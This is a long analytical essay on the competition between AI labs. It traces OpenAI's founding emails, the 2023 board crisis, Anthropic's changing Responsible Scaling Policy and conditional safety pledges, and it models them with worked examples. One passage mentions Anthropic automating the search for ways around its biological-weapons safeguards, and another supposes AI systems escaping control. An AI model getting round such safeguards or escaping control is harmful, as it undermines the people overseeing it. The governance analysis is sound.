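In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first." The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's website.

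Altman proposed a non-profit foundation that would own the technology and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed, and that December they announced OpenAI with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers.

OpenAI and DeepMind both wanted AGI to be safe and benefit everyone, but they disagreed about how many people should control it. Hassabis thought one careful team would be safest. Musk feared DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman thought that if many actors had similarly powerful AI, they could keep any bad actor in check.

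OpenAI's launch set off a contest for researchers. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counteroffer, and he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding staff's agreed salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000. By February, Musk was telling Brockman that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

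Hassabis felt betrayed by Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who had listened to DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In Mallaby's account, they then used what they had heard to help start a competitor.

OpenAI promised to spread its technology as widely as possible. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever conceded that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, openness could help someone unscrupulous. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore share less as it got closer to its goal, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." So OpenAI's openness was partly a way to compete for staff. But OpenAI did not hide its plan to become less open. In March, Brockman drafted an answer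 for *Wired* magazine saying that giving away all its research might not be the best approach in the long run.

### Musk's demand for control

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had realised they would need computing power worth billions of dollars. In a timeline published during its court fight with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says he agreed that summer that a for-profit company was the next step. OpenAI chose what to include in the timeline, but it reproduces the emails. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, be chief executive and control the company initially, though he expected that control to "change quickly" as the board grew.

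On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had been afraid to raise their concerns. They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and said they shared that fear but objected that Musk's terms would let Musk become a dictator too. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough, though all of them still said that nobody should control AGI alone.

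In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he wanted to attach it to Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned that a laboratory too small to compete could make things worse by publishing, because Google would copy its advances. OpenAI's other leaders refused to join Tesla, and Musk left the board in February. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which capped its investors' returns and answered to the non-profit. In 2023 Musk founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI.

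### Anthropic and the chatbot it held back

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They shared OpenAI's stated aim of making powerful AI safe and beneficial. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, writing in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, reported a more specific complaint, that OpenAI was releasing its products too fast.

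In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The LessWrong *Book review* says OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.

The evidence that Anthropic held back a working AI system in 2022 comes mainly from Anthropic, which published its account after ChatGPT's success had made holding back look admirable. But Anthropic began selling access to Claude less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, so it very probably did have a working system in 2022. Its motives are harder to establish, because it was a small company and may also have lacked the computing power to serve the public.

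The evidence that fear of Anthropic hurried OpenAI's chatbot launch is moderately good. Hao and Warzel described rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Citing three people who were there, they reported that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. The review only paraphrases Mallaby, whose sources may overlap with theirs. OpenAI had other reasons to launch, such as wanting to learn from users, so the rumours probably affected the date more than the decision to launch.

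If these accounts are right, Anthropic's restraint failed because OpenAI did not know about it. Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumoured, but the rumour was wrong about what the company planned to do with it. Announcing the decision might have helped, but it would also have revealed to OpenAI how advanced Claude was, and OpenAI might not have believed the announcement.

ChatGPT's popularity then weakened AI companies' reasons for waiting. Mallaby writes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Anthropic said it released Claude because the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. The release was reasonable for a single company, since withholding Claude would no longer keep powerful chatbots off the market, but it also gave OpenAI and Google another product to compete with.

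### OpenAI's board and its staff

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. As the non-profit's board, it had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. They accused the board of undermining the mission and said the directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission".

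Both positions can follow from the same mission. If the directors could not trust what Altman told them, they could not make sure that OpenAI's work was safe, and a company that nobody can oversee may be worse than no company. The staff could answer that breaking up OpenAI would only send its researchers to Microsoft, where no non-profit board would supervise them, although their own threat to go there made that move likely.

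In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave OpenAI was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they expected the company to become much more important than any individual. When the board removed Altman in 2023, staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and that threat decided the outcome. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, had by then signed the letter too.

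The employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, while the directors from outside the company held no shares.

It is less clear that the crisis was about safety. Two days after the removal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues", according to an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026). A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development as the cause. The new board had an interest in that conclusion and released only a summary. One known quarrel was about safety. A month before the removal, Helen Toner, a director, had co-written a paper praising Anthropic for delaying Claude and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting"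 that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Altman complained that the paper harmed OpenAI.

During the crisis the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in 2025, Sutskever said the proposal would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He said he had been unhappy about it but the other directors were more supportive, and he did not know which side had made the first approach. A merger would have joined two rivals with the same stated aim. Some of the directors were apparently willing to hand OpenAI to a competitor, which suggests that they cared more about the outcome than about which company produced it. But the talks ended within a few days, and staff who were threatening to leave over Altman's removal would probably not have stayed to work under Amodei.

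The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, another review of Mallaby's book, lists OpenAI's board among several failed experiments in governing AI. It also lists Hassabis's hope for an international body, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, to oversee the last steps to AGI.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they promised a single product, a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and a business model that would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. This was an implied criticism of OpenAI. With nothing to sell, the company gave its rivals less reason to rush out products, but it competed with them for researchers and raised $1 billion within three months. It also planned to advance capabilities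 as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

Altman's first email to Musk relied on the replaceability argument, which philosophers had discussed long before. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Without disputing the prediction about the other chemist, Williams objected that this reasoning ignores each person's special responsibility for what he himself does, and requires George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so would produce better consequences.

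Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), was more sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, but he attacked the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes without lunch. In the same way, if each of twelve AI companies brings dangerous systems forward by a month, each can call its own effect small, but together they remove a year of preparation.

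George's situation differs from an AI founder's because there is only one job, and by taking it he keeps the zealous chemist out. When OpenAI was founded, Google kept DeepMind, so there were then two laboratories instead of one. A founder who joins a race can make the outcome safer only by winning, by slowing the others down or by changing how they work.

In a made-up example, several founders apply the argument to one another. Each lab believes that, without competitors, it would have a 90% chance of building AGI safely and any other lab would have a 50% chance. Each additional lab makes all of them hurry, which lowers all these chances by 5 percentage points. The labs are equally likely to finish first.

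If one lab is already at work, a founder who stays out expects a 0.50 chance of a good outcome. If he joins, he expects (0.85 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.65, so he joins. The table continues the calculation for later founders. Its last column applies if the labs are in fact equally careful and each would have a 0.70 chance on its own.

| Labs already competing | Newcomer's estimate if it stays out | Newcomer's estimate if it joins | Actual chance after it joins |
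|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Every founder up to the seventh expects to improve the chance of a good outcome, but together they reduce the actual chance from 0.70 to 0.40. No lab wants to drop out either, because the others would remain. When the second lab arrives, the first lab's own estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.65, but if it quit, it would leave AGI to a rival that it rates at only 0.50.

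The argument can still be right for one founder. If the founder is right about how careful the second lab is and how careless the first is, the second lab's entry raises the actual chance from 0.50 to 0.65. But seven labs cannot each be more careful than the other six, so a founder should be suspicious of an argument that every rival could also make.

The feared rival has also changed since 2015, when it was Google. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans to Brockman and Sutskever, calling it "Maybe another reason to change course". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book suspects that China is mostly a rationalisation, since Altman and Musk started their race for unrelated reasons and more hostile countries have agreed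 on nuclear treaties. This suspicion is unfair to anyone who honestly fears a Chinese lead, but the emails support the reviewer on the order of events.

### The race to the top

Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", not a race to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like forces to spread them. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have to match them, and detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the whole industry. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

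He also admits to "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and adds in a footnote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

This is a stronger argument than replaceability, because Anthropic does not have to win or even be the most careful. In the scenario above, each newcomer sets every lab back 5 percentage points. If Anthropic's conduct persuaded all the labs to take precautions worth more than 5 points, its entry would help even if it were no better than the rest. Brockman had a similar hope for OpenAI, writing in January 2018 that it should keep other actors "honest and open via leading by example". Within three years, some of his colleagues were leaving to set a different example at what became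 Anthropic.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's "top" is, in his view, "woefully inadequate". He also uses Amodei's own footnote to argue that if a company can set an example from second place, it does not need to lead. He worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices just to get hired, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

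Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy each other's safety commitments. Anthropic published a written policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. But the British government had also asked leading companies for such policies that autumn, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. In 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment from both, but says neither has fully kept it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Amodei's evidence about recruits is first-hand, but he names neither the practices nor the companies, and he has an interest in the conclusion.

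Rivals copied ChatGPT just as readily, with Google and Anthropic both offering chatbots within four months of its release. Customers can quickly tell whether a chatbot is useful, but few people can tell whether a company follows its safety policy. Market pressure therefore rewards companies for announcing safer practices even if they carry them out badly.

### The charge of self-interest

Musk went to court with the charge that talk of safety hides commercial ambition. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity" by creating a for-profit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to pay its non-profit more than $130 billion, remove both men as leaders and undo its restructuring. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case.

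The jury therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the original mission, Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* notes. OpenAI's lawyer still said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and insisted that the two men had enriched themselves, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict supports neither the claim of sabotage nor the claim of enrichment. Musk said he would appeal, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports.

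The documents are more informative than the verdict because they show that the founders expressed the same fears in private as in public, which is some evidence that they were sincere. Musk told Brockman in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In January 2018 Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said OpenAI should not risk the world in a close race.

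Other documents show that money mattered too. In their letter of September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, which they called wrong. Two days later Musk's associate Shivon Zilis told him that they wanted to continue with the non-profit. But on 6 November Brockman wrote in his private notes that their "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", a kind of for-profit company. Musk's lawyers quoted this as proof of a secret plan. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* includes more of the notes, in which Altman suggests telling Musk that he is free to pursue AI inside Tesla. The longer version sounds less like a plot, but the founders' position had still changed since September. They also doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed, so wanting a for-profit company doesn't prove they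 were greedy.

Musk's record is just as mixed. He gave OpenAI $38 million and, by OpenAI's account, later declined shares in the for-profit arm several times. But in 2017 he had demanded a majority stake, and OpenAI says he told his co-founders he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He warned for years against corporate control of AI, then merged xAI into his own conglomerate.

The companies' costly choices are evidence too. Anthropic probably gave up an early lead in a huge market by delaying Claude, although nobody knew in 2022 how large the market would be. Amodei says his company has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that it sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice. OpenAI's choices became more commercial as it needed more capital. It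 capped investors' returns in 2019 and abandoned the cap in 2025. By March 2026, investors valued it at $852 billion.

A company that raced only because it distrusted its competitors might step aside if one of them seemed careful enough to be trusted with AGI. None of these companies has done so, though each could reply that no competitor has earned that trust. Both distrust and the wish to win probably motivate them.

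Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei expects to notice in time if this is the case, or to stop if he does notice.

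## Pledges to stop that depend on what rivals do

AI companies have made several promises of restraint, including Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. The most important promises are in writing, and over the years the companies have made more of them depend on what their rivals do. A conditional pledge is a promise of restraint that lapses or weakens if others do not show the same restraint.

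### Promises from 2018 to 2024

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

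Joining the leader would remove a competitor, which makes a race safer in most models. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the leader was careful enough, and a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will rarely judge any of them careful enough. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, so it was trying to take the lead itself when it made this promise.

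OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the charter's promise to step aside among the arrangements that kept the company's incentives sound, along with a cap on investors' returns that the company later dropped. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it.

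Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was stricter, because the promise did not depend on finding a worthy rival. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which required stronger protections for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

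In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did, but each company set its own level and judged whether its models exceeded it.

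### Permission to lower safeguards

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the exception now covered much more than a rogue state. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

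OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that year that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

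These clauses rest on marginal risk, the danger that a company adds to what already exists. This is a version of the replaceability argument, and how well it works depends on the type of danger. If one company's chatbot will explain how to make a particular weapon, a second chatbot that does the same adds little danger, since a terrorist needs only one. The argument is weaker for accidents. If each of two AI systems independently has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10 per cent, so the second system nearly doubles the risk.

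### How the pledges unravel

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how small differences between people can decide whether a crowd riots. In his threshold model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have. The model can also describe companies that relax their safeguards once enough of their rivals have.

Suppose that four developers, A, B, C and D, will relax once 0, 1, 2 and 3 others, respectively, have done so. A relaxes regardless, which leads B to relax, then C, then D. If B's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only A would relax, because B and C would each be waiting for a second rival and D for a third.

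| | A | B | C | D | Who relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All four |
| B slightly more patient | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Only A |
| The same, but B wrongly believes that C has relaxed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | All four |

Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the first industry was reckless and the second responsible, although the two industries differ by one step in one company's policy. Inferring what companies value from their industry's outcome is therefore risky.

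In the bottom row, B wrongly believes that C has relaxed its safeguards. B therefore counts two relaxed rivals, A and C, and relaxes too. C then sees that A and B have relaxed and does the same, followed by D. By the time B discovers its mistake, C really has relaxed, so B's policy gives it no reason to restore its safeguards. The false rumour about Anthropic's chatbot in 2022 may have affected the launch of ChatGPT in much the same way.

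OpenAI's clause offers some protection against this because it requires rigorous confirmation, which a rumour doesn't provide. Its promise to stay more protective than the careless rival also helps, though less than it seems to. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, three companies are at 8, and a newcomer at 2 releases a dangerous system. If all three have OpenAI's clause, and each judges that its own change adds little to the risk, they could all drop to 3. Each would still be more protective than the newcomer, but the newcomer's level would determine how low they could go.

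### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Under the new policy, the company no longer promises to hold back a model whenever its safeguards are inadequate. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

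Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. For AI that could automate research, its promises differ more from what it recommends for all developers. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even governments could not steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and test its models for dangerous tendencies, but it does not guarantee that the results will meet the recommended standard.

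The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals that are "not hard commitments" and reports whether it has met them. In Risk Reports, also new and due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers models above a certain level of capability and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

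Anthropic gave a collective-action argument for the change, saying that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Lab A reasoned the same way in the two-lab example when it expected its rival to go fast.

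PC Gamer reported that the commitment to pause was gone, but Anthropic kept a narrower version of it in an appendix. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
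- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which careless companies overtake a responsible one that pauses, "has not yet arisen". The footnote in version 2.2 had already made an exception for that situation. The larger change applies when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are.

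| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close to a highly capable model | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Must delay until it can show the risk is contained |
| All that are close are careful | The same | Must delay until it matches them |
| At least one is close and careless | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
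| It cannot tell | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | No clear duty to delay |

Anthropic's old policy required evidence of a rival's carelessness before the company could relax, while the new one requires evidence about its rivals before it has to wait. Such evidence is hard to get because companies keep their most capable models and their security arrangements secret. If four rivals were close, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being able to prove that it was careful, there would be only a 41 per cent chance that all four could. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

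### What a costly promise is worth

Critics of the change can answer that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. A company will be careful without a promise if it loses nothing by it. Rivals and governments want to know what the company will do when a competitor is about to overtake it, and Anthropic now has no firm promise for that case.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He thinks breaking them made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another later, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. He describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In terms of the threshold model, Anthropic treated its rivals' behaviour as fixed when its own decision might lower their standards too.

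But a promise that a company won't keep is worse than none, because others will plan around it. Mowshowitz himself thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its old promises. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), writing in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also preferred honesty about constraints, though they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Two months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI's new principles left out its promise to step aside, but the company had been moving in that direction for years, so the omission is poor evidence that Anthropic's decision influenced it.

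Anthropic's argument is convincing against a promise to stop alone for as long as it takes. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks or months, since a leading company might lose some of its lead but still be able to compete. Anthropic could also have kept the old rule, with its exception for careless rivals, until it had evidence that it needed the exception.

Self-interest may have played a part, since a binding promise to pause is a commercial risk for a company that needs investors. Anthropic had also changed commitments as they came due. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each safety level's tests before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its third safety level, it stopped requiring that level's security measures to protect against sophisticated insiders. It gave a safety reason each time, arguing in the second case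 that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. The reasons may be good, but rivals have to judge from outside whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because keeping it would have been burdensome.

### Amendments, and a threshold met

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company might also pause in situations the appendix did not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This answers the charge that Anthropic had ruled out stopping alone, but rivals can't rely much on a promise to consider pausing. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed guaranteed access to a complete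 Risk Report from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The amendments also changed the definition of a highly capable model, which determines when a duty to delay can arise. By July, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research, in a way likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they bring a ninefold gain in a normal year and an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a doubled one.

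*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had seen the private version of the report, and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved nevertheless leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

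Anthropic also disclosed that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. This is relevant to Mowshowitz's doubt about whether Amodei would notice in time that he ought to stop. A promise to act at a threshold is of limited use if the company learns months later that it has crossed the threshold.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to delay, because the duties in the appendix also depend on evidence about competitors. The company said it was evaluating the implications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's first filing in October that it would admit embedded evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.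 The delay is better evidence of sincerity than any wording in the policy, but no competitor could have counted on it beforehand.

### Stopping if everyone else stops

Conversely, a company can promise to stop if all the others stop. It risks nothing by signing, because it never has to stop alone, and the argument that careless rivals would overtake it no longer applies. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes close, but it commits the company only to equal their precautions, so Anthropic can continue if they all do.

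The wording of a conditional pledge can determine whether anyone stops. Suppose four developers each promise to stop once the other three have stopped. All are willing, but each waits for the others, so none of them stops. The promises have to take effect together, for instance on a fixed date after the last developer has signed. Many treaties similarly enter into force only when enough countries have ratified them.

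The companies also have to decide who must sign. If they require everyone to, a single holdout can block the agreement. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some still have not. Requiring fewer signatures makes agreement easier but leaves competitors outside it. The right number depends on how soon those competitors could build a dangerous system. A one-year pause can safely exclude a company that is five years behind, but not one that is three months behind.

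Companies would also need to agree on what counts as stopping. A ban on large training runs might still let a company improve an existing model or use it to automate research, and each company would be tempted to interpret the gaps in its own favour.

Finally, each party must be able to find out quickly if another has cheated. In an assurance game, this mainly reassures them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do best to sign and carry on in secret, so the agreement can survive only if the others would detect the work before it gave the cheater a decisive lead.

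Signing is so easy that it is weak evidence of good intentions. A company could sign while confident that somebody else will refuse. But once its rivals had signed, it could no longer use them as an excuse, and a refusal to sign would be informative. Amodei has called pausing or stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he doesn't object only to doing it alone. An agreement to slow down might attract companies that would never sign one to stop.

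### Have companies kept their promises?

No study can yet show whether companies would keep a promise to stop when stopping would put them at a serious disadvantage, but researchers have examined easier promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

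The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its models well but said nothing about it would get no credit. Actual compliance may therefore be better than the scores suggest, especially on security, where firms have reasons to keep quiet. But undisclosed compliance is little help to a rival deciding whether to trust a promise. The commitments also demanded much less than giving up a leading model would, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a company would give one up.

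The Seoul commitments produced more documents than the White House ones. By the end of 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 of them had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. These scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether the companies followed them, and a company can fully comply with a framework that is vague.

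Anthropic's new public goals are easier to check. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had met one of them almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it thought it could probably achieve, and it judged for itself whether it had met it.

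The law has also begun to turn some voluntary promises into duties. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers can still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company that finds a promise too burdensome can therefore legally rewrite it before having to keep it.

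## Campaigners for a halt and campaigners for gradual rules

California's law regulates the race to build more powerful AI without stopping it. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe favor this approach and want to tighten the rules gradually while improving AI companies from inside. Others want governments to halt the race. Each camp has accused the other of making a catastrophe harder to prevent.

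### How each camp expects to succeed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long worked on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI, changed its strategy in 2023. It now wanted the major governments to reach "some international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI" (MIRI, 2024). It had noticed policymakers discussing the risk of extinction more seriously. Members of its staff later drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI applications.

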